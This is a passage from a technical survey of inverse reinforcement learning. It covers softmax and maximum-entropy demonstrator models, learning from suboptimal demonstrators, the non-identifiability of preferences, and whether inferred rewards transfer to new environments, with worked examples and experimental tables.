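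Ramachandran and Amir also state that when the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy, Ng and Russell's first algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. This prior makes small rewards exponentially more likely than large ones, which has the same effect as an L1 penalty. The match with the margin rule is looser. When α is small and there are two actions, the logarithm of the probability rises almost in proportion to the margin, as in Ng and Russell's sum. When α is large, it levels off as the margin grows, so the smallest margin matters most. In the three-state world with a flat prior on rewards between −1 and 1, the most probable reward then approaches (−1, 1, 0.31), which breaks the tie that the sum leaves in state 1.

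The main drawback of Bayesian methods is the amount of computation they require. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) reports that by 2022 researchers had demonstrated these methods only in fairly simple settings, such as small worlds with discrete states.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues combined probabilities with the matching of features. Many mixtures of policies can have the same feature totals as an imperfect demonstrator, and Abbeel and Ng give no principle for preferring one of them. Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy. Among all probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average feature totals, it selects the most spread-out one, which adds no preference beyond those needed for the match. If the world is deterministic, the answer has a simple form in which the probability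 of a path is proportional to

exp(the total reward along the path).

The weights in this reward are those that make the recorded paths most probable. The computer finds them by repeatedly comparing the demonstrator's feature totals with the model's expected totals and raising the weight of any feature the demonstrator collects more of, until the totals agree. The model's policy then earns as much as the demonstrator under any reward built from those features, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. In a deterministic world the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

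A softmax over whole paths differs from Ramachandran and Amir's softmax over actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same road. A softmax over actions splits the drivers evenly between the two roads out of A, so the two routes that share a road get 25% each and the third gets 50%. The maximum-entropy model, which uses a softmax over whole paths, gives each route a third. Under a softmax over actions, the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

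The researchers wanted to predict how people drive. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each road segment by features such as its speed and number of lanes. After learning from 20% of the usable trips, each model predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
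|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model did best, but only slightly better than the softmax over actions, and the rule that every driver takes the fastest route didn't do much worse. The test measures only how well the models predict routes. The learned costs, such as 1.4 seconds for each additional road segment, couldn't be checked because nobody knew the drivers' true costs.

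When actions have random effects, the entropy of a path includes randomness that the agent didn't choose. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising it biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The usual remedy is causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. The demonstrator then maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising, and the optimal policy is again a softmax over actions, with values that satisfy

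V(s) = (1/β) × log(the sum over actions a of exp(β × Q(s, a)))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of V at the next state).

β plays the role of α. The demonstrator's values account for the randomness of its own future actions, unlike in Ramachandran and Amir's model. Every action has nonzero probability, so any recording is possible, however many mistakes it contains.

The softmax assumption allows for mistakes and also lets the observer infer how strongly the demonstrator prefers an action, because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. If an agent leaves state 3 on 29% of its visits and α is 1, the margin under Ramachandran and Amir's model is 0.9. An optimal agent would never leave, whether the margin was 0.9 or 0.09. But this inference depends entirely on the model. Doubling the reward and halving α gives the same behaviour, and someone who makes the same serious mistake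 every day will seem to like its consequences.

### Several demonstrators and slack in the inequalities

Another approach loosens the inequalities, so it needs no formula for how mistakes arise. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider an observer who watches one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones. For each weaker demonstrator, the observer knows a bound ξ on how far the demonstrator's value can fall below the optimal value in any state. Their example is a racing team with data from professional drivers, test drivers and young talents.

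The optimal demonstrator gives the usual inequalities, which require every margin to be at least zero but set no upper limit. Each weaker demonstrator adds upper limits, because the value it loses must not exceed ξ. This loss is the sum of the margins of the actions it takes, each weighted by how often it takes that action, with later visits discounted. Once we know its policy, the loss is linear in the margins, so the limit adds one linear inequality for each starting state.

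Suppose a second demonstrator in the original three-state world takes the shortcut from state 1 to state 3, and we know that it loses at most 0.09 in value by doing so. The loss is 0.9 × (r(2) − r(3)), so r(2) − r(3) is at most 0.1. With r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 1, the optimal demonstrator's actions alone are consistent with any r(3) from 0.474 to 1. With both demonstrators, r(3) must be at least 0.9.

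A weaker demonstrator is thus most informative when it behaves very differently from the optimal one but loses little reward. Poiani and colleagues point out that the feasible set doesn't shrink at all if the two behave identically, or if ξ is so large that no policy could lose more. The observer also still needs one optimal demonstrator, so the original difficulty remains.

Kim and colleagues removed that requirement in May 2026. Each of their demonstrators has a declared level of suboptimality ε_k, an upper bound on the difference between the best possible return and its own. Their rewards depend on the state and the action, are never negative and add up to 1. They multiply returns by 1 − γ, so that every return lies between 0 and 1. A reward is feasible if there are numbers v(s) such that

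v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of v at the next state) for every state s and action a

(1 − γ) × (the average of v over the starting states) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k,

where d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The first line ensures that v is at least as high as the optimal value in every state. The second requires the demonstrator's return, r · d_k, to come within ε_k of this upper estimate. The same v serves for all demonstrators because the optimal values depend on the reward and not on who is acting. Everything is linear in r and v, so each additional demonstrator adds only one inequality to the program. (Other researchers use the same loss as a graded score called reward compatibility, instead of a cut-off.)

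The slack makes the true reward feasible again for the demonstrator that circles. If rewards depend only on the state and add up to 1, the true reward is (0, 0.5, 0.5), and circling from state 1 loses about 0.135, which is within a declared level of 0.15. But this level also allows the reward (0.46, 0.46, 0.08), under which circling loses about 0.11 and state 3 is the state to avoid. The observer needs other demonstrators to rule out this second reward.

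### When imperfect demonstrators are enough

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and the true reward stays in it as long as the declared levels are correct. Kim and colleagues show that the set shrinks strictly if and only if the new demonstrator would lose more than its declared level under some reward still in the set. They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Let Z be the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators have used, and let p be the share of discounted time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's declared level is below p/Z, because a reward spread evenly over the Z pairs makes every earlier demonstrator optimal while the new one loses exactly p/Z.

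For example, the demonstrator that circles uses three state-action pairs. A second demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then alternates between states 2 and 3. It spends 43% of its discounted time moving from state 3 to state 2, which the first never does. Any declared level below about 0.14 makes the feasible set smaller.

Two theorems compare the remaining rewards with the feasible set of a truly optimal demonstrator. They measure the mismatch by the largest loss that the truly optimal behaviour incurs under any remaining reward. The first theorem bounds this mismatch by the distance from the optimal occupancy measure to that of some demonstrator, or a mixture of several, plus the corresponding declared level. This bound is useful when a demonstrator or a mixture comes close to optimal behaviour.

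The second theorem does not require a near-optimal demonstrator. Take a wrong reward, under which the optimal behaviour would lose more than some small δ. Suppose there is also a correct reward, one that makes the optimal behaviour optimal, under which some demonstrator k loses almost exactly its declared level, to within δ. Suppose finally that the optimal behaviour's lead over k is larger under the wrong reward than under the correct one. The demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward is then the sum of three parts:

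- the optimal behaviour's own loss, which is more than δ
- the increase in its lead over k, which is positive
- the loss of k under the correct reward, which is at least ε_k − δ.

The total exceeds ε_k, so demonstrator k's inequality excludes the wrong reward. If every such reward meets these conditions for some demonstrator, the mismatch is at most δ.

This requires declared levels that are nearly exact, since a loose bound excludes very little. It also requires the demonstrators to make different mistakes. If they all take the same wrong action in some state, a reward that swaps the merits of that action and the right one raises nobody's loss, so no upper bound on losses can exclude it. At best, the result is the feasible set of an optimal demonstrator, which still contains constant rewards and many others.

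A simple case shows how this differs from fitting a softmax model. An agent chooses once between two actions, of which the first is better. One demonstrator takes the first action 90% of the time and has a declared level of 0.1, while many others always take the second and have a level of 1, the largest loss possible. The inequalities for the poor demonstrators exclude no rewards, so only those for the good demonstrator matter, and they allow the second action to be better by at most 0.11. Kim and colleagues prove that with enough poor demonstrators, a maximum-entropy estimate can strongly favour the second action, because it fits all the recordings at once. They give a similar counterexample for methods that learn from rankings, though it leaves out the comparison that would have helped most, between the optimal demonstrator and the mediocre ones.

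### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. In one test, the first demonstrator chose the right action at one portal, the second at two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator that did so at all 20. In the other, each demonstrator chose the right action at a different portal and ignored the rest. The method chose a reward from the feasible set by maximising the demonstrators' advantage over a poor baseline. The researchers then measured how much the truly optimal behaviour would lose under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

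| Demonstrators | Feasible-set method, with 1 | With 20 | Maximum entropy, with 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each better than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more impressive because no single demonstrator was good. Every demonstrator also had the same declared level of 0.1, which is encouraging because it means the method didn't depend on an exact figure for each. However, a constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, since no behaviour loses anything under it. The recovered rewards therefore hardly contradict the optimal policy, but the measure doesn't show how strongly they favour it.

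The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training with one demonstrator, the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time. With all five, this rose to 75.2%. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

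This comparison favours the new method, whose training rewarded the demonstrators' advantage over a baseline set of answers in which every tool was "unknown". That gave the model direct evidence that "unknown" is a bad answer, which the maximum-entropy method did not have. Real annotators also don't label their mistakes this clearly.

### Preferences and irrationality

All these repairs assume something about how the demonstrator falls short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot be learned along with the reward from any amount of behaviour.

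"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same one. Every reward is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

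Some of these pairs are very simple. In one, the reward is zero and the planner always produces the observed policy. In another, the reward is 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for any other, and the planner maximises immediate reward. Reversing the sign of that reward and having the planner minimise it gives the same policy.

The ambiguity matters for an agent meant to help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy the agent follows, some reward makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss possible under any policy and any reward. An agent that can't exclude any reward therefore can't rule out a loss that large. Watching the person in more situations may not help, because someone who minimises a reward everywhere behaves exactly like someone who maximises its negative everywhere.

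Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists do elsewhere, does not solve the problem either. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a short instruction to the program for any pair that fits gives a program for the observed policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The simple pairs above need only the policy and a short instruction, so they are all close to this minimum. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases contains more information than their behaviour alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex. Even if the observer found it, reversing the signs of both planner and reward would give an almost equally simple account with the opposite reward.

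The argument isn't fully formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and acknowledge that nobody has settled what that means. The sign reversal is harder to dismiss than the rest, since it takes only a few extra symbols in any ordinary language.

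### Wrong models of behaviour

In practice, observers choose a model of behaviour and hope that it is close enough. Joar Skalse's Oxford thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which draws on papers with Alessandro Abate, examines how close it must be. Skalse points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science, so any usable model is wrong to some extent. For each standard model, the thesis gives necessary and sufficient conditions on how the demonstrator may depart from it without leading the observer to faulty conclusions.

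For example, suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's full policy, allows rewards to depend on the action, and fits Ramachandran and Amir's softmax model exactly. The more often the demonstrator takes an action in a given state, the higher that action's inferred value. The inferred reward therefore has the right optimal policy if the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is the best one, even if α is wrong or the mistakes don't follow the softmax pattern. The inferred differences in value between actions may still be far off. If the most frequent action in any state is a mistake, the inferred optimal policy will include that mistake.

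People repeatedly make the same kinds of mistakes, such as planning only a few steps ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who found that these mistakes mislead an observer who assumes they are random. Researchers can build known biases into the model of behaviour or learn the model from data. Skalse expects both approaches to reduce the error but not eliminate it.

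How much this matters depends on the observer's purpose. An apprentice that only has to imitate doesn't need the demonstrator's true reward, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds however the demonstrator chooses its actions. The problem is serious for a scientist who wants to know what someone values, and for a machine meant to serve a person's goals better than the person can.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such observers must add assumptions that no observation can justify. They call these assumptions normative and conclude that they can be simple. People evidently share some of them, since we judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it. The softmax model contains one such assumption, that α is positive. A negative α, which describes someone who prefers worse actions, explains the same behaviour with the opposite reward.

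### What a declared bound buys, and where it could come from

A declared level of suboptimality is also a normative assumption, but a weaker one than the softmax model because it doesn't specify how mistakes arise. It directly limits when the reward's signs can be reversed. In the original three-state world, reversing the signs of (0, 1, 1) gives a reward equivalent to (1, 0, 0). A demonstrator that starts in state 1 and settles in state 3 would earn 0.1 of a possible 0.53 under (1, 0, 0), so any declared level below about 0.42 excludes that reward.

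The bound doesn't exclude weaker versions of the same preference. At a declared level of 0.1, the reward (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) remains feasible. It also makes state 1 the best state, but by a margin so small that the demonstrator loses little reward by staying away from it. The bound therefore rules out rewards under which the demonstrator loses a lot overall, but it can still allow rewards that misrepresent what the demonstrator prefers.

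To exclude reversed rewards of every size, the observer has to know that one demonstrator is better than another. Kim and colleagues add such knowledge as an inequality,

r · (d_i − d_j) ≥ ε_ij,

where ε_ij is the least amount by which demonstrator i outperforms demonstrator j. If this amount is positive, no reversed version of a reward that fits can fit as well, and no constant reward fits either. The amounts add up along a chain. If A beats B by at least 0.1 and B beats C by at least 0.2, the best and worst possible returns must differ by at least 0.3.

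These numbers describe the unknown reward, so by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument they can't come from behaviour alone. A racing team could use lap times, but only because it already knows that drivers want to be fast. People could also judge which of two performances is better, as they do when they rate language models' answers. This is often easier than writing down a reward, although raters have their own biases.

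If the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high ones and lowering them gradually while checking how well the learned reward performs on validation data. A constant reward satisfies all the inequalities even when every declared level is zero, so the observer can tell that the levels are too low only from a measure of performance that doesn't assume the demonstrators were right.

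## How far optimal actions can pin down the reward

Even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake, its actions don't determine a single reward. In the original three-state world, if we set r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 1, every value of r(3) from 0.474 to 1 is consistent with the demonstrator's actions. Statisticians call r(3) partially identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would narrow it to a range but not a single value.

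That hardly matters to an apprentice working in the same world, but Ng and Russell wanted more from the reward, which they call the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). If that is right, an observer who has found the reward can predict what the demonstrator would do in a world that works differently. Economists have wanted to make this kind of prediction since 1976, when Robert Lucas pointed out that people change their habits when government policy changes, so past habits are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy.

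### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every world with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Multiplying a state reward by a positive number, adding a constant to it, or doing both gives an equivalent reward, and they prove that no other change does.

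We can remove this freedom by rescaling every reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. In the three-state world, this means setting r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 1, because every feasible reward is lowest in state 1 and highest in state 2. No two values of r(3) in the range are then equivalent, since any two lead to different behaviour in some world.

A constant reward fits any behaviour, however many environments the observer watches the agent act in, so Amin and Singh require a method to find the right answer only when the true reward isn't constant.

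### Potential shaping

If the reward can depend on the action and on the next state, there is another way to change it without changing the optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit it to a 1999 paper by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell. Pick any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

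R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step's reward now subtracts Φ(s) for the state the agent leaves and adds γΦ(s′) for the state it enters. The next step subtracts Φ(s′), which is worth γΦ(s′) after discounting and cancels the amount just added. Over an infinite path, only the first subtraction remains, so the total changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This amount doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so every policy's return from s₀ shifts equally and the best policy remains the best.

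Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a geometric version of the argument in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The shaping terms are perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures, so adding a shaping term to the reward does not change the difference in return between any two policies. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

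Shaping is harmless in a new world only if we write the reward in terms of where the agent goes. Suppose the reward is (0, 1, 1) and we use the demonstrator's values, (9, 10, 10), as the potential. The shaped reward is then −0.9 for moving from state 2 or state 3 to state 1, and 0 for every other move in this world. An observer might instead store the shaped reward as a table indexed by state and action, with −0.9 for the alternative action in states 2 and 3 and 0 for everything else. The two versions are the same in the original world.

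Now suppose that the two actions in state 3 swap their effects. If the reward is attached to moves, staying in state 3 still carries no penalty, so the agent stays. If the reward is attached to actions, the demonstrator's usual action still carries no penalty even though it now leads to state 1, so the agent leaves state 3 every time. Starting from state 3, an agent with this action-based reward collects at most 6.68 of the true reward instead of 10.

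The cancellation also works for only one discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if shaping leaves the observed behaviour unchanged, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies under a different discount factor.

### A choice the demonstrator never faced

State-only rewards avoid the trouble with action labels, but they can also fail in a new environment. For example, the same three states could be connected differently, so that an agent in state 1 or state 2 stays there forever. In state 3, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that sends it to state 2 with probability 70% and to state 1 with probability 30%.

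With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, so the gamble is worth 7 from the next step on. Staying is worth 10 × r(3).

| r(3) | Staying in state 3 | The gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | Gamble |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7 | Stay |

Both rewards make the demonstrator's policy uniquely optimal in the original world, but they make opposite actions optimal here. Ng and Russell's claim therefore holds for the demonstrator's actual reward, but an observer has only a reward that explains the demonstrator's actions, and that reward may not transfer. Their linear program gives a reward equivalent to (0, 1, 1), under which the agent stays. If r(3) is really 0.6, an agent that stays loses 0.9 × (7 − 6) = 0.9.

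The range shrinks if the observer can watch the demonstrator make this choice. If the demonstrator stays, r(3) must be at least 0.7, and if it gambles, r(3) must be at most 0.7. The observer can then offer another gamble, with the probability set at the middle of the remaining range. Each choice halves the range, so after ten well-chosen gambles it is about 0.0005 wide.

### Choosing which worlds to watch

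Amin and Singh use the same gamble to measure the reward of every state at once. They first assume the observer can build any environment with the given states, and they proceed in two stages.

The first stage finds the best and the worst state. The observer groups the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay or switch to the other state in its pair. An optimal agent ends up in the better of the two, so a single world eliminates half of the candidates for best state. Repeating this with the remaining candidates finds the best state, and a similar process of elimination finds the worst.

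In the second stage, the agent can stay in its current state forever or gamble between the best and worst states. The gamble's probabilities can differ from state to state, so each new world lets the observer halve the range of possible rewards for every state. Finding d rewards to within ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, takes on the order of log(d/ε) worlds, or about 20 for 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01.

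No real experimenter has this much control. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze, but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. Moving the walls can still be informative, because it can lengthen the route to one reward until the animal settles for a smaller one nearby. Amin and Singh suggest a greedy rule for choosing among the available worlds. For each world, the observer works out the least that the demonstrator's response could narrow the remaining set of reward functions, then picks the world where this minimum is largest.

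The greedy rule works well because observing a world never excludes more rewards after other observations than it would have before them. If the best strategy is guaranteed to exclude a certain volume of rewards with n worlds, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume using n × ln(V/ε) worlds, where V is the initial volume.

They tested this on 10 by 10 mazes with a simulated optimal agent. One cell had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had 0. They measured error as the largest mistake in any cell, averaged over 20 simulations.

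| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| One maze (best found among 100 mazes and several penalties) | More than 5 |
| 25 mazes, better of two random methods | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, greedy choice | 0.27 |

The result for a single maze is very poor, since guessing 5 for every cell would give an error of exactly 5. An error of 0.97 is still too large, because it nearly equals the difference between the cells worth 1 and the empty ones. The greedy method reached about that level after 16 mazes and was still improving after 25, while the random methods seemed to have stalled.

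### Learning from surprises

In many applications the observer can't choose the worlds. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh considered an assistant that carries out a series of tasks for the same person. The reward in each task is the sum of a known part, such as a bonus for parking the car, and an unknown part that is the same in every task, such as consideration for other drivers. The assistant proposes a policy for each task. If the policy loses more than ε compared with the best one, the person is surprised and demonstrates what to do.

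When the assistant can choose the tasks, the known part of the reward makes learning easier. Suppose the person can stay in state 3 or go to state 1, which has a total reward of 0, and the task adds −0.8 to the reward of state 3. If the person stays, r(3) must be at least 0.8. Because the added rewards are known, they also fix the scale of r, and only the additive constant remains undetermined. The number of tasks needed to learn r to within ε grows as log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states.

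When the tasks come in an arbitrary order, the assistant keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the rewards still possible. It acts as though the reward at the centre were the true one. A surprise occurs when the person's policy is better than the assistant's under the true reward but no better under the reward at the centre. This gives an inequality that cuts the ellipsoid through its centre. The assistant discards the half that violates the inequality and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the other half.

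Amin and colleagues show that with d unknown rewards between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε),

where ε is a loss in average reward per step. For three states, one of which serves as the zero point, d is 2, and with ε = 0.1 there can be at most 48 surprises, no matter how many tasks follow. For 100 states the bound is about 119,000, which is too large to be much comfort. They also prove that some sequences of tasks force any method to make a number of mistakes that grows at least as fast as d × log(1/ε).

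The assistant may never learn the reward. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration is enough for it to act correctly from then on, even though most of the ambiguity about the reward remains. But the bound doesn't limit when surprises happen, so a new kind of task could still cause one after years without any.

### When choice frequencies turn inequalities into equations

To an observer who knows the softmax parameter β, a softmax demonstrator's choice frequencies reveal the sizes of the margins, which turns the inequalities into equations. Under the maximum-entropy version of the softmax model, the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s satisfies

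(1/β) × log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − v(s).

Now replace Q(s, a) with the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value at the next state, and rearrange:

r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected value of v at the next state).

In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy, and no other rewards produce it, so the reward is known up to a function of the state. The last two terms are a shaping term with potential −v.

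We can check this by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The observer sees k probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so only n(k − 1) are independent. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. In the three-state world, when rewards can depend on the action, an optimal demonstrator leaves all three values and all three margins undetermined, while a softmax demonstrator leaves only the values undetermined.

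Observing a second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor can also determine the values. Suppose one demonstrator has γ = 0 and cares only about the immediate reward. From its choice frequencies, the observer can infer how much more reward it gets for one action than for another in the same state. A demonstrator with γ = 0.9 weighs the same difference plus 0.9 times the difference in value between the states the two actions lead to. Subtracting the first demonstrator's difference from the second's and dividing by 0.9 gives the difference in value between those states. The observer gets v(2) − v(3) in state 1 and v(3) − v(1) in state 2, so it knows v, and therefore r, up to a constant.

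Cao and colleagues prove that two worlds with different transition probabilities also determine the reward up to a constant, as long as no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, is a shaping term in both worlds.

If the reward depends only on the state, a single world may be enough. States 2 and 3 of the original world lead to the same places, so their values differ by r(2) − r(3). With β = 1, a demonstrator in state 1 chooses state 2 over state 3 about 61% of the time if r(3) is 0.5, and about 52% of the time if it is 0.9. The observer could therefore predict the response to the gamble without offering it, if the softmax model is right.

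This doesn't work in every world. Suppose that day and night alternate whatever the agent does, and that γ is 0.9. Adding 0.9 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 1 from that of every night-time state doesn't change the agent's choices, because each night's penalty, after discounting, cancels the previous day's bonus. For deterministic worlds, Cao and colleagues show that the observer can find a state reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. No state leads to both day and night in one step, so day states aren't linked to night states.

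### Worlds that are too similar

Cao and colleagues' condition for two worlds either holds or fails, but in practice the worlds need to differ by a good margin. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, in which only the second has a reward. In one world, the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, and in the other they have a tiny effect in one state. The two worlds satisfy the condition for any nonzero effect, however small.

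However, the demonstrator has so little influence in either world that its behaviour is almost optimal for the reward with its sign reversed. With a limited number of recordings, an observer could easily accept the reversed reward. An agent that used it in a third world, where actions matter a great deal, would lose about 4.8, on a scale where receiving a reward of 1 for ever is worth 10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with angles that measure how far apart the shaping terms of the two worlds are. If the angles are large enough, any reward that fits both demonstrators closely also works well in every other world.

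Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with the idea of choosing worlds. Their setting is a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but has to pay a skilled operator for every demonstration. The learner first cycles through the available worlds until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then always picks the world where the best policy depends most on aspects of the reward that are still uncertain.

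The largest loss in any of the available worlds then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Villin and colleagues emphasise that this rate doesn't depend on the number of worlds, although their bound on the length of the first phase is a multiple of that number. In their experiments, a much shorter first phase was enough, and the method learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives needed. The guarantee assumes a softmax demonstrator and a learner that knows the demonstrator's β. If the learner has the wrong β, the guarantee includes an extra error term.

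### What other kinds of data leave open

People can also compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better. Skalse and colleagues worked out what would remain unknown about the reward even with unlimited data of each kind from one world. In their analysis, the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. In noisy comparisons, the person is more likely to choose the worse behaviour if the two returns are close, in the same way as a softmax policy.

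| Data | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | The values, and the sizes of the positive margins |
| A softmax policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among the next states |
| Noisy comparisons of short pieces of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and the rewards for moves that no run can include |

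Comparisons of short pieces leave so little of the reward undetermined because the person can compare a single move with doing nothing, which has a return of zero. Noise in the person's choices also helps, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart the options are. Without mistakes, the choices would reveal only the order of the options, which isn't always enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. For example, knowing that state 2 is better than state 3, and state 3 better than state 1, doesn't settle whether to accept the 70% gamble.

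The ambiguity in all four rows is harmless for an agent that stays in the same world, because every reward that fits has the right optimal policies. It can matter when the agent moves to another world. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 100 for A and −98 for B, so the demonstrator behaves the same way under both. If the action always leads to B in the new world, it earns 1 under the first reward and −98 under the second.

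Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every action whose transition probabilities change, and that the action's average reward in the new world can then be any number. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it doesn't apply to Ng and Russell's state-only rewards. It is also consistent with Cao and colleagues' more encouraging result. A reward fails to transfer when the new world makes a difference between two candidate rewards matter, and a demonstration in the new world is informative for the same reason.

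### Averaging over the rewards that remain

Sometimes the observer must decide what to do in a new world without seeing the demonstrator there. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* divides the existing methods into three groups. Some use any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it will work there, some minimise the largest possible loss, and some minimise the average loss over all the rewards that fit.

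With the 70% gamble, a cautious observer would stay in state 3, because staying is worse than gambling by at most 2.26, when r(3) is 0.474, while gambling could be worse than staying by 3. An observer who gives every r(3) in the range equal weight would also stay, because the average r(3) is 0.737 and the gamble is better only below 0.7. But the observer could instead give equal weight to every size of the margins in states 1 and 3, using the same range for both. The average reward is then equivalent to an r(3) of 0.655, and the observer should gamble.

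The paper finds a similar problem with the common choice of weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally. In some worlds, one policy is optimal for a larger share of these rewards than another, so the observer favours certain policies before seeing any data. To fix this, the paper limits the sizes of the values and margins instead of the rewards, in a way that gives every deterministic policy the same weight.

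After rescaling, the average, or centroid, then gives a reward of 1 to the demonstrator's action in each state it visits and 0 to every other action there. This follows from the earlier description of all the rewards on actions, in which the observer can choose any values and any nonnegative margins. The values are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. The margins average to the same positive number for every action the demonstrator didn't take. The centroid therefore only restates the observed actions.

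In the paper's simulations, the demonstrator moved right for a few steps in a 10 by 10 grid and then stopped. In the new grid, the actions were reversed, so "right" moved the agent left. The centroid-based policy tended to repeat the demonstrated actions in the cells where the demonstrator had taken them. It was similar to a policy designed to match the demonstrator's visits to each state-action pair as closely as possible. This makes sense if the demonstrator liked the actions themselves, but not if it wanted to reach the cell on the right.

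In the three-state world with the swapped actions, an agent using the centroid as its reward takes the usual action in state 3 and leaves, just as if it had copied the policy. Any state-only reward with r(3) strictly inside the original range would make it stay. The advantage over copying therefore comes from assuming that the demonstrator cares about where it is and not about which action it takes. The demonstrator's behaviour in the original world fits both possibilities, but seeing it stay in state 3 after the swap would rule out the centroid.

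## Estimating the inequalities from finite data, 2019 to 2026

In practice, an observer using Ng and Russell's inequalities has to estimate the transition probabilities by trying the actions and counting how often each state follows. The estimated inequalities are slightly wrong, so a reward that satisfies them may violate the true ones.

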